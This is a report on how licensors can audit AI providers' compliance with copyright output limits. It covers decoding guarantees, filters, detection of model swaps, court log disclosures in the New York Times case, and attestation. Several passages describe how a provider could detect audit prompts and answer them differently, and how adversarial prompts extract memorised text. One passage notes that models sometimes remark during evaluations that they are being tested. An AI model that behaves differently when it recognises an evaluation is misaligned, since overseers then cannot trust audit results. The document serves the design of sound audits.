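A cap across all users is almost impossible to enforce. Ordinary quotation would soon use up the shared allowance, although one shared count would need no more memory than one session's count. If other companies run the model in their own products, the provider would also have to collect a count from each of them. And a user who has already saved part of the text can publish it, which no count can undo.

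### Near access-freeness

A different approach limits how probable a copy can be. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, start from a "safe" model, which is one trained without access to the protected work. It might still write a passage from the work by accident, but the chance is tiny. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every possible output:

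P(output) ≤ 2^k × P(output from the safe model)

The number k is a budget measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the allowed probability. Suppose the safe model gives every token of a 200-word passage a 50% chance, which is generous. The passage has 267 tokens, so the safe model would write it with a probability of 2^−267, or about one in 10^80. The limit on the real model depends on k:

| k, in bits | Highest chance of writing the passage |
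|---|---|
| 100 | Less than one in 10^50 |
| 247 | About one in a million |
| 260 | About 0.8% |
| 267 or more | No limit |

When k is small, this is a very strong guarantee, and it also covers near copies. The chance that the model outputs any altered version of a passage is at most 2^k times the total probability that the safe model gives to all such versions.

Vyas and colleagues also define a weaker version that limits the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which can hide rare copies. For example, suppose a model writes the 200-word passage in 1% of its answers and otherwise behaves exactly like the safe model. The strict version would need k to be at least 260, but the average version would need only about 2.6, because the 260 bits used in 1% of answers are averaged with almost none in the other 99%. A licensor offered a "mathematically guaranteed" system should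 ask which version the guarantee uses.

The limit applies to each answer separately, so if each one has a one-in-a-million chance of reproducing a protected passage, someone who asks a million times may well get it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can meet the definition of near access-freeness and still reveal k bits of its training data with each answer. A 200-word passage stored as ordinary text is about 9,600 bits, so at ten bits an answer a user could recover it in 960 answers. Cohen also proves that a near access-free model can reproduce a work from a single prompt that describes only its ideas. These proofs use models designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that the method may still be useful in many ordinary settings. In practice, Cohen reports, an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi reliably got infringing outputs from a protected model, though their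 version of the protection differed from the original.

Training a separate model without each of 1,000 licensed books would be prohibitively expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead divide the training data into two parts, with each protected work in only one of them. They train a model on each part and combine the two so that an output is likely only if it is likely under both models. For any protected work, one of the two models has therefore never been trained on it. The method fails if that model's data contains copies of the work or long quotations from it. Bestsellers are widely quoted, so the books a model is most likely to memorise are also the hardest to confine to one part. Several critics consider deduplication on this scale infeasible.

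Cohen reports that Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that near access-freeness gets the law wrong, because someone who copied a book cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the same words from another source. Near access-freeness also fails to match a licence's cap on words, for the simpler reason that the cap does not depend on what another model would have done. A safe model might well recite the Gettysburg Address from other sources, so a near access-free model may recite it too, even where the cap counts it. The definition also permits a model to repeat text that the user pastes in, since the safe model would do the same. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor.

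### Newer methods with a guarantee

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) runs a safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, beside an ordinary model such as Llama 3.1 70B. It combines the two models' probabilities for every token, so it does not need to exclude each book separately.

The system combines the next-word probabilities of an ordinary model and a safe model using a weighted geometric mean. Suppose the next word in the book is "clock". The ordinary model gives it 98% and all other words together 2%, while the safe model gives the reverse. With equal weights, the two models cancel out and "clock" gets 50%. Moving that far from the safe model uses about 1.8 bits of a budget set for the whole answer, and the system chooses the weights to stay within that budget. If the prompt itself looks memorised, as the first line of a famous novel would,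 the system reduces the budget before it starts answering.

Tokens on which the models agree use little of the budget, and the system saves the rest for later. This improves the writing but weakens the protection against long copies. Suppose the budget is half a bit per token and the first 267 tokens of an answer use none of it. The system could then use one bit on each of the next 267 tokens, exactly enough to copy the 200-word passage in the earlier example. Real passages usually need more than one bit per token, but over a long enough answer the system could save enough for those too. The main guarantee also uses the average version of near access-freeness, although He and colleagues show that the method can satisfy the strict one.

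The method was tested on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, where it closed at most 75% of the gap in copying between the ordinary model and the safe one. That figure averages six measures of similarity, so it does not show how many copied runs of more than 200 words remained. With Llama 3.1 70B, the method took about 1.1 times as long as running the model alone. Two earlier methods that also pair models are harder to apply, because CP-Fuse needs models trained on separate data and TokenSwap needs a hand-made list of words.

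Cohen, in a paper revised in February 2026, proposes a different standard that protects people who use a model without trying to copy. It compares the real system with an imaginary "clean room" in which the user has a model trained without the work or anything derived from it. The standard guarantees that a user who would be very unlikely to copy in the clean room is also unlikely to copy in reality. Cohen proves that differential privacy provides this guarantee if the training data meets a strict deduplication requirement.

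This guarantee helps a novelist who worries about accidentally reproducing someone else's sentence. It does much less for a licensor, because it doesn't cover users who deliberately try to obtain the book, including an auditor who sends the opening lines and asks for the rest.

### Which promises an outsider can check

The table ranks the methods by how precisely a provider can state its promise and how easily an outsider can test it.

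| Method | The most precise promise | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on each answer | No answer contains more than 200 consecutive words of an indexed book | One longer run disproves it, and the repeat-back test may show the filter at work |
| Filter with a running count | No session contains more than 5% of an indexed book | Long conversations, once the contract defines a session |
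| Near access-free decoding | The chance of a copy is at most 2^k times the safe model's | Only with both models' probabilities, which a provider would have to supply |
| Refusal training | The system refuses a stated share of listed requests | Send the list and count, which shows little about other requests |
| Unlearning | The model scores below a set level on tests of recall | Continuation tests, though a filter may hide what the model remembers |
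| Deduplication | The training data contains at most one full copy | Not possible from outside |

A licensor should also consider methods lower in the table. The filter runs on the provider's servers, so it does not protect the book if another company obtains the weights and runs the model itself. It also gives no protection if a customer is allowed to switch it off. Deduplication and unlearning change the model, so their protection stays with the weights. For a model that other companies will run, a licence could require the provider to reduce memorisation before release and every company that runs the model to keep a filter on.

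## Whether the tested system is the one the public uses

An audit result applies to one version of a system, tested through one access route on certain dates. A provider can run an output filter in its chat app but not in its API, and it can change either product overnight. A licensor that tested the API in March may therefore know little about what the chat app will write in June.

### Changes that customers don't see

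Some model names include a date to show that they refer to a fixed version. Ahmed and colleagues tested two models with dated names, "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" and "claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219", and two without, "gemini-2.5-pro" and "grok-3". Even when the version is fixed, the provider can change the filters, the hidden instructions and the software that runs the model.

The researchers did their testing within about a month because such systems change. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app before they published, yet the procedure still worked on some systems after 90 days. GPT-4.1 sometimes answered a request it had refused earlier, so a different reply on a different day does not prove that the provider has updated anything.

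Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often unannounced changes happen. They monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The probabilities fluctuate a little between requests, but a lasting shift in their average means something has changed.

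Researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has roughly a one-in-five chance of changing during a 90-day audit. When the researchers asked four companies about some of the changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

Nearly all the changes the researchers found were in open-weight models, which many companies host. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Their method needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned them.

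A model's name can also stay the same while the provider replaces the model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of them in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026, it began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. An audit of the first model would not show whether the second keeps to the licence limits.

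Requests for one model can also reach servers with different configurations. The same paper describes faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Suppose a similar fault sends 5% of requests to servers without an output filter, and those servers always reproduce a certain passage when asked. An auditor who requests the passage three times will miss it 86% of the time, and one who requests it 30 times will miss it 21% of the time. Thirty requests in the same minute may all reach the same server, so the auditor should spread them over several days and accounts.

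### One model, several routes

The API is the easiest route to test, but the public is more likely to use the chat app, which adds hidden instructions and filters. Ahmed and colleagues' trial with *The Great Gatsby* worked through the ChatGPT web app but not reliably through the API, which suggests that the difference can affect copying. Even two API routes can have different rules. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring answers of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, but not from the same models on its own API. The change blocked the one-token requests that Chauvin and colleagues were sending, though that may not have been its purpose.

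Business customers may have different settings. Microsoft lets Azure customers turn off its filter for protected text, so a test of the default settings does not show what every customer's users see. A provider can also vary the system by country. After the Munich ruling on song lyrics, OpenAI could have blocked the nine songs only for users in Germany. A worldwide licence therefore needs tests from more than one country.

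Customers who fine-tune a model create a version with its own weights. An outside auditor cannot test a version that a customer keeps private. The auditor can fine-tune its own version if the provider sells that service, but the test results apply only to that version.

Resellers add more uncertainty because they may not serve the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that one reseller's answers, sold as output from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own service. A long verbatim passage from a reseller is therefore weak evidence against the named provider until the tester has reproduced it through an official service.

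### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for whether two endpoints give the same range of answers. It can compare a reseller with the official service, or one endpoint with itself a month earlier. It works as follows:

1. Choose 25 prompts. The researchers used fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked for a continuation.
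2. Send each prompt about ten times to each endpoint, with the same decoding settings, and keep the first 50 tokens of every answer.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Add the average count for pairs from endpoint A to the average for pairs from endpoint B, then subtract twice the average for pairs with one answer from each.
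5. Shuffle the answers between the two endpoints at random many times and recalculate the score. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles score as high as the real data, conclude that the endpoints differ.

Suppose two answers from endpoint A agree at 20 positions on average, two from endpoint B also agree at 20, and an answer from A and one from B agree at 12. The score is 20 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 16. If both endpoints served the same model, answers from A and B would also agree with each other at about 20 positions, and the score would be close to zero.

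With about 250 answers from each endpoint, the test detected watermarked or quantised versions of a model with a median success rate of 77.4%. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The test almost always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected a swap between the smaller and larger Llama 3.1 models only 75% of the time.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers have published their code, so others can repeat the test.

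Later tests are cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list of items such as letters, numbers or colours. Because models differ in which items they choose most often, the auditor sends each prompt 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the official service. In tests on 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method usually detected a swap. For the four models studied in more detail, more than 99.5% of its verdicts were correct. Each audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

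Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues check whether a model has changed using only 15 short answers each time. They look for prompts on which the model's two most likely first words are almost tied. At temperature 0, the endpoint sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the weights can make one of them disappear. The method doesn't work where the provider fixes the temperature at 1, as with Claude Fable 5 through Amazon.

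### What a match or a mismatch leaves open

Miao and colleagues point out that when their test finds a mismatch, it cannot distinguish a substituted model from an added search tool or another change in the surrounding software. For some models, a minor change of settings was enough to cause a mismatch. *KBF* (2026), which compares tests of this kind, cites a study of 34 pairs of companies serving the same model. In ten of those pairs, the two companies' versions looked further apart than two different models. A licensor that compares the chat app with the API should therefore expect a mismatch, which is a reason to repeat the book test on the second route but not evidence of a breach.

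A match between the endpoints is weak evidence that the safeguards are the same, because none of these prompts mentions a licensed book. A filter that blocks verbatim runs of 201 words has no effect when a prompt asks the model to choose a colour, so the provider could switch the filter off the day after the audit and the endpoints would still match. To check whether the safeguards have changed, an auditor should also resend some requests that the system blocked during the audit.

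The tests are better at detecting changes to the model itself. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code, and after 42 training steps their test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time. If a provider retrained its model to stop reciting one book, the change would probably show up in answers about other subjects too.

### Providers that recognise the auditor

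Companies have interfered with outside scrutiny before. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the keyword searches Japanese regulators were using to find scam advertisements in its Ad Library, ran the same searches itself and deleted the results. The regulators' searches then found fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and also mentions a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

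These cases involve advertising and a news feed. For language models, researchers have mostly studied what a dishonest provider could do. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider a provider that recognises likely audit prompts and sends only those to the genuine model. They also tested a provider that mixes two versions at random. When a quantised version of Llama 3 70B supplied 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution only about as often as it would raise a false alarm. Cai, Shi and colleagues conclude that no test based on software alone is reliable against a determined provider.

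Someone auditing a book licence is easy to recognise, because few ordinary customers quote the first sentence of an obscure history book and ask for the next page, and the account may be in the publisher's name. Some recent models have also generated comments during evaluations that someone is probably testing them.

A provider could also fix its model only for the titles that an auditor has tested. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) analyses a platform that shows one model during the audit and switches to another afterwards. If the auditor can only repeat its old questions, the new model only has to match the old answers to those questions and can behave differently everywhere else.

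Suppose a publisher tests 50 of its 1,000 books, finds that the system reproduces long passages from five of them, and reports this. The provider adds all 50 books to its filter, and a repeat test finds no long passages. If 10% of the other 950 books are also at risk, a test of 50 of them chosen at random has about a 0.5% chance of including none of the books at risk. If 1% are at risk, the chance is about 60%.

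Some auditors mix in check questions whose true answers they already know. If the provider alters m of n answers, and each of k check questions has a probability q of escaping its notice, Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance of catching the provider as:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

One paper shows that in a fairness audit with 400 questions, a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. Even 100 check questions that the provider doesn't recognise as checks would expose this just 39% of the time. A licence audit is harder because the provider needs to alter only the answers that would have copied a book. With 100 check questions, the auditor has an 8% chance of catching a provider that alters eight answers in 10,000.

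Godinot and colleagues propose that the provider answer many more questions than the auditor will check. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the provider from learning which ones. The provider would have to falsify far more answers to be sure of passing. This approach suits a classifier that answers yes or no better than a model that writes 400 words at a time. It also requires the provider's cooperation, and the provider could still filter every answer in the audit set without filtering what the public receives.

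### Testing like an ordinary customer

A licensor can better check that it is testing the public system by making some of its requests look like everyone else's. Staff or contractors can send them from personal accounts, without telling the provider, through the app the public uses. This hidden test has to be small, because an ordinary customer does not send 300,000 requests. Twenty accounts sending 50 requests a day each would take 300 days to send that many.

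A small test is enough if it uses passages that the system has already reproduced. If a passage appears in 10% of answers, 29 requests have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. The auditor can send the same requests on the same days from ordinary accounts and from its known account. If the passage keeps appearing in the ordinary accounts but never in the auditor's, the provider may be treating the auditor differently, although the accounts might also have different settings or reach different servers.

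*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison designed to avoid recognisable patterns of requests. But it needs a local copy of the genuine model, which a licensor will not have for a closed model such as GPT-6.

Unannounced dates make it harder for a provider to prepare for an audit. A provider that runs its filter for only three months of the year can pass an annual audit every time if it knows the date. If the licensor tests on four random dates, and each test would detect a missing filter, the chance that all four fall within those three months is 0.4%. Random dates are much less effective against short lapses. If the filter is off for one month in twelve, four tests will miss the lapse about 70% of the time.

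Each round should include titles that the licensor has never tested, along with some it has, to check that earlier fixes still work. The illustrative audit of 1,000 books cost $3,200 in API fees, so four rounds a year would cost $12,800, and someone would also have to read the flagged answers. The licensor can treat four clean rounds as one larger sample only if the system has stayed the same throughout.

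Between rounds, comparing the endpoint's answers with stored ones every day would cost less than $18 a year, even at the highest price that Miao and colleagues report. At the usual 5% threshold, though, 365 daily tests would raise about 18 false alarms. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses e-values, which are scores that average no more than 1 if nothing has changed. The tester multiplies the daily scores into a running product and raises an alarm when it reaches 20. If the endpoint never changes, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

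Terms of service may forbid automated use of a chat app, accounts under false names or attempts to defeat safeguards. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that many AI companies' terms are legally enforceable, partly because copyright may not protect a model's weights or its answers. When they wrote, companies had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order. A licensor is less free to ignore the terms, because it has a business relationship with the provider and may need to use the results in a dispute. A suspension would also end the test and reveal which accounts belonged to the auditor.

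The licence can settle most of this in advance. It can allow the licensor to test at any time, from any account and without notice, up to an agreed number of requests. It can also forbid the provider from identifying those accounts or treating them differently, although a licensor would struggle to detect a violation from outside.

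## Evidence that only the provider can supply

Unlike an outside tester, the provider can check what other customers received, calculate how likely the model is to write a given passage, and read the settings of its own filter. *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft shows how hard it can be to get this evidence. The newspaper is not suing over a licence, but like a licensor, it wants to know how often ChatGPT gives people its text word for word.

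### The argument over the newspaper's examples

Exhibit J to the *Times*'s complaint contains examples of copying by GPT-4. OpenAI called such copying "a rare bug" and claimed that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts. It could check this claim because its API logs recorded what customers typed. OpenAI searched the logs for the Exhibit J examples soon after the complaint, according to a later motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the *Times* and the other outlets suing OpenAI call themselves in court.

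The two sides were still arguing about the exhibit in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court to order the newspaper to produce the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on it. A licensor should expect the same demand, so it should keep records of its failed attempts as well as its successful ones.

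Even with every prompt disclosed, Exhibit J could show only that GPT-4 was able to copy articles, not that any reader had received a copy. Music publishers had the same problem when they sued Anthropic over song lyrics. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) describes how the court dismissed some of the publishers' claims, partly because they had not shown that users' prompts had produced copies of the lyrics. That evidence is in the provider's logs.

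### Twenty million conversations

The *Times* asked for ChatGPT's logs in the spring of 2024. OpenAI kept conversations in searchable form for 30 days and then deleted or compressed them. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete. The news organisations wanted a sample of 120 million conversations, but OpenAI argued this would cost too much and offered 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024.

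OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. In a brief filed that November, OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Even on that figure, up to 2,000 might be relevant. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, she considered the logs relevant both to the alleged copying and to OpenAI's claim that the *Times* had manipulated evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

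By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, but an AI tool had blacked out 19 billion pieces of text to protect users' privacy. Wang called the result unusable. A more readable version arrived on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The news organisations complain that this version still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made their articles harder to find.

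Both sides' experts searched the logs for copied articles. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, gives these rates:

| Whose expert searched | Verbatim copies per million conversations |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 |
| *The New York Times* and the Daily News group | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | 0.02 |

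OpenAI's rate comes from 24 copies in 20 million conversations, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. According to the brief, the longest copies were 29 and 43 words. If that is right, none of the conversations would have breached a cap of 200 consecutive words, but a 43-word copy would breach a 5% cap if it came from an article shorter than 860 words.

If a provider checked 20 million random conversations and found no copied passage of more than 200 words, it could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the true rate was below 1.5 in 10 million. If the model handled, for example, a billion conversations a day, that would still allow up to 150 breaches daily. An outside tester would have to send 20 million requests that looked like ordinary use to match this precision.

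### Rare in the logs, possible on request

The logs show what people received when they used ChatGPT for homework, recipes and everything else. They say little about what would happen if more people asked for articles. Both sides therefore also ran prompting tests, which OpenAI's brief describes:

- OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers.
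- He then used adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each outlet in the case. More than 9,400 prompts recovered 2.3% of the text on average.
- Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis sent more than 250 million prompts, some of them to models that OpenAI has not released. They extracted part of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those.

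OpenAI presents all three results as evidence that copying is rare. But the plaintiffs claim more than 10.8 million works, so 2.6% could be as many as 280,000 articles. The first study is weaker evidence than its 68,000 answers suggest, because only 710 articles were independent trials. With that sample, up to 0.4% of the claimed articles, or about 46,000, might still be reproducible with the same prompts.

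Which result matters to a licensor depends on its contract. If the contract limits what customers receive, finding 24 short copies in 20 million conversations is good evidence for the provider. If it limits what users can get, as The Bookseller's wording of the HarperCollins deal suggests, the 250 million prompts are more relevant, and the logs cannot show compliance.

### What the logs leave out

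The sample does not represent everyone who uses OpenAI's models. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the exclusions include temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise conversations. API customers are missing too, and the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all of the API logs. This gap is serious because anyone who wanted to extract a whole book would probably write a program that uses the API, as Ahmed and colleagues did.

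People may also be more likely to delete a conversation in which they have copied a book. Suppose users delete 5% of conversations, and 1 in 10,000 of the deleted ones contains a long copied passage. The rate over all conversations would then be at least 5 per million, more than 30 times the upper limit that a sample of the remaining 95% would seem to imply if it contained no such passages.

In their sanctions motion, filed in July 2026, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations selected for this sample, some because it had deleted them after the preservation order and others because of what it called a processing error. They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. According to the motion, OpenAI also told the court in May 2025 that it had no way to search large numbers of logs for specific content, although it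 had built a collection of 78 million conversations by June 2023 and had tools that could search it.

These are one side's allegations, and the public version of the motion hides much of the evidence. 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejects them and cites the need to protect its users. In earlier filings, OpenAI described the 78 million conversations as incomplete and unrepresentative. It also told the plaintiffs that they had been able to inspect the collection since April 2025.

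In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before it introduced a filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs could show how the system behaved without the filter. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the experts on both sides listed 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations. If those include the 24 that OpenAI's expert found in the later sample of 20 million, the older 88 million contained at most 44, or 0.5 per million. That is less than half the rate in the later sample, so the filter may not be the main reason that copying was rare. But the older logs contain no web searches, which can also put an article's text into an answer, so the two samples differ in more than the filter.

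### Where the case stands

OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organisations all asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on 4 September 2026. For now, the plaintiffs are pressing their claims about copied answers only against Microsoft, because they think the claims against OpenAI won't be ready until the court rules on sanctions. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and to find that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying if OpenAI had produced them properly. If the court agrees, the 24 copies will be weak evidence.

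Stein had not decided the summary judgment motions by 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). By July the dispute over evidence had taken at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings. The *Times* had spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, Associated Press). Few book publishers could afford that, but a licensor can settle most of these questions before it signs.

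### Log checks under a licence

The simplest arrangement is for the provider to compare every answer with the licensed books before deleting its logs, and to report each copied passage over the limit. Only those passages from customers' conversations would have to leave the company. The licensor would have to trust the provider's software, its list of books and its honesty. Wang rejected that arrangement in the *Times* case, where the provider was also the defendant.

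A random sample is a poor way to find rare breaches. If one customer extracts a complete book in a single conversation out of ten billion, a random sample of 20 million conversations has a 0.2% chance of including it. A search of all the logs would find it if the logs are complete.

The licensor can test whether the provider's log search is complete by planting conversations. Its staff could use 100 ordinary accounts to paste in 300 words of a licensed book, ask the system to repeat them, and record which attempts succeed. The provider's search should find every successful attempt. If all 100 succeeded and the provider had lost 5% of its logs at random, the chance that the search would still find them all is about 0.6%. The parties would have to agree that these copies are not breaches, since the tester supplied the words.

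Logs also need labels, because text that the system fetched from the web may fall under a different licence from memorised text. The log should record the model version, the product, whether search was on and which pages the system fetched. According to the news organisations' motion, OpenAI told them that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs, so a licence should also require the provider to document those fields.

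### Giving an auditor the weights and the filter

An independent auditor inside the company could learn things that outsiders cannot learn from logs or prompts. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send prompts must find failures by trial and error, and often cannot tell what caused them. Auditors with the weights can search for failures more efficiently, examine the model's internal activity and fine-tune it to uncover behaviour that its safety training hides. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, code and the company's own test results.

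For an output limit, the greatest benefit of access to the weights is that an auditor can calculate extraction probabilities instead of estimating them. In the earlier example of 1,000 books, a starting point every 200 words gives 400,000 in all. At each one, the auditor gives the model 50 tokens of the book and calculates the probability that it would produce the next 267. This means processing about 127 million tokens, fewer than the 160 million that the black-box audit would have generated to test only 10,000 starting points. An outsider would need 40 billion answers to measure a 0.1% chance at each of the 400,000 points by sampling, with a standard error of a tenth of the rate.

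Without handing over its weights, the provider can run a scoring service that accepts a passage and returns the probability of each token. The auditor could check that the service uses the public model by comparing these probabilities with how often the passage appears in ordinary answers. If the service gives a passage a 30% chance under the public decoding settings, about 30 of every 100 answers should contain it. A count of 10 would suggest a different model, different settings or a filter.

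The calculation covers only the prompts and exact wording the auditor supplies. Covering near copies requires Cooper and colleagues' beam search. For a reasoning model, the auditor would have to score the passage after many samples of hidden reasoning.

Next, the auditor can compare the results with the filter's index. Suppose 2,000 of the 400,000 passages have at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, and the index covers 1,990 of them. The auditor can then identify the ten unprotected passages, which an outside tester could easily have missed. The auditor can also see how long a match must be to trigger the filter, whether the filter ignores spelling changes and whether it detects passages split across replies. The provider's records should also show which customers can turn the filter off and on which dates it failed.

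According to the sanctions motion in the *Times* case, OpenAI compiled lists of *Times* content and then kept only the text it judged likely enough to reappear in answers. That may be a sensible way to save effort, but the protection then depends on how well the provider predicts memorisation. An auditor should therefore see the passages the provider left out of the index and the threshold it used.

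Auditor access is useful only if the parties agree on how it will work. In the *Times* case, the plaintiffs had to inspect OpenAI's training data in one room in San Francisco, on laptops that OpenAI supplied. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later complained that OpenAI engineers had erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. A licence can settle in advance what software the auditor uses, what hours it works and whether it may keep its results. The licensor still has to trust the auditor, and the auditor has to trust that customers use the same weights and index it saw.

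### Proving which model and filter ran

Cryptography can help link the files an auditor inspected to the answers customers receive. The provider first publishes a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing even one weight or index entry would change the hash. The provider must then prove that the files with those hashes produced a particular answer, which it can do in two ways.

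A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a model whose weights match the published hash, without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust the provider's computers. The provider turns the model's calculation into a large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows values that satisfy all of them, including the weights. Anyone can check the proof, but producing it is slow. In 2024, *zkLLM*, by Sun, Li and Zhang, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. Later systems are faster, but proving every answer from a much larger commercial model would still take far more computation than generating the answers.

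Checking an output limit may not require a proof about the model, since the limit concerns only the text of the answer. The provider could prove, without revealing an answer or anything about the weights, that the answer contains no run of more than 200 words from the licensed books. This would take much less computation than a proof about the model. The licensor would still need a way to check that the provider had included every answer. For example, each customer could receive a hash of their answer and check that it appears in a public list.

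The cheaper way is to use a chip that can run a program in a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment. It works as follows:

1. The chip calculates a hash of the software as it loads.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The customer or auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the version that the auditor approved.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests when a model runs on confidential-computing hardware. Cai and colleagues concluded that software tests alone cannot catch a provider determined to evade them, and they suggest this kind of hardware as a practical alternative.

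The licensor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the machine. Tampering is a concern because the provider, or a cloud company it pays, keeps the machine in its own building. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read secrets from the memory of protected Intel and AMD servers. With physical access and a stolen key, an attacker could produce a signature for software that never ran.

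Neither method shows that the filter is effective. A filter with an empty index would produce valid proofs for every answer, and so would one that catches only exact copies when the model changes one word in every 150. The hash confirms that the filter is the one the auditor examined, so its value depends on the audit. The hash also covers only answers that come with a proof. If a provider sends 5% of requests to ordinary servers, customers will notice only if their app requires a valid signature for every answer.

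### What Anthropic agreed to in the lyrics case

In October 2023, Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had infringed their copyrights in song lyrics. They asked the court to order Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards against copied lyrics and to stop training future models on unauthorised copies. The two sides settled the first request in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee signed on 2 January 2025. They left the second for the court to decide.

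Anthropic promised to maintain the safeguards on its current models and products and to apply safeguards consistently to new ones. It may change the safeguards if the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". While the case lasts, the publishers can notify Anthropic in writing that the safeguards are failing to block lyrics. Anthropic then has to investigate and reply in detail, explaining when and how it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it will not. The publishers can go back to the court at any point, and the court can enforce the agreement.

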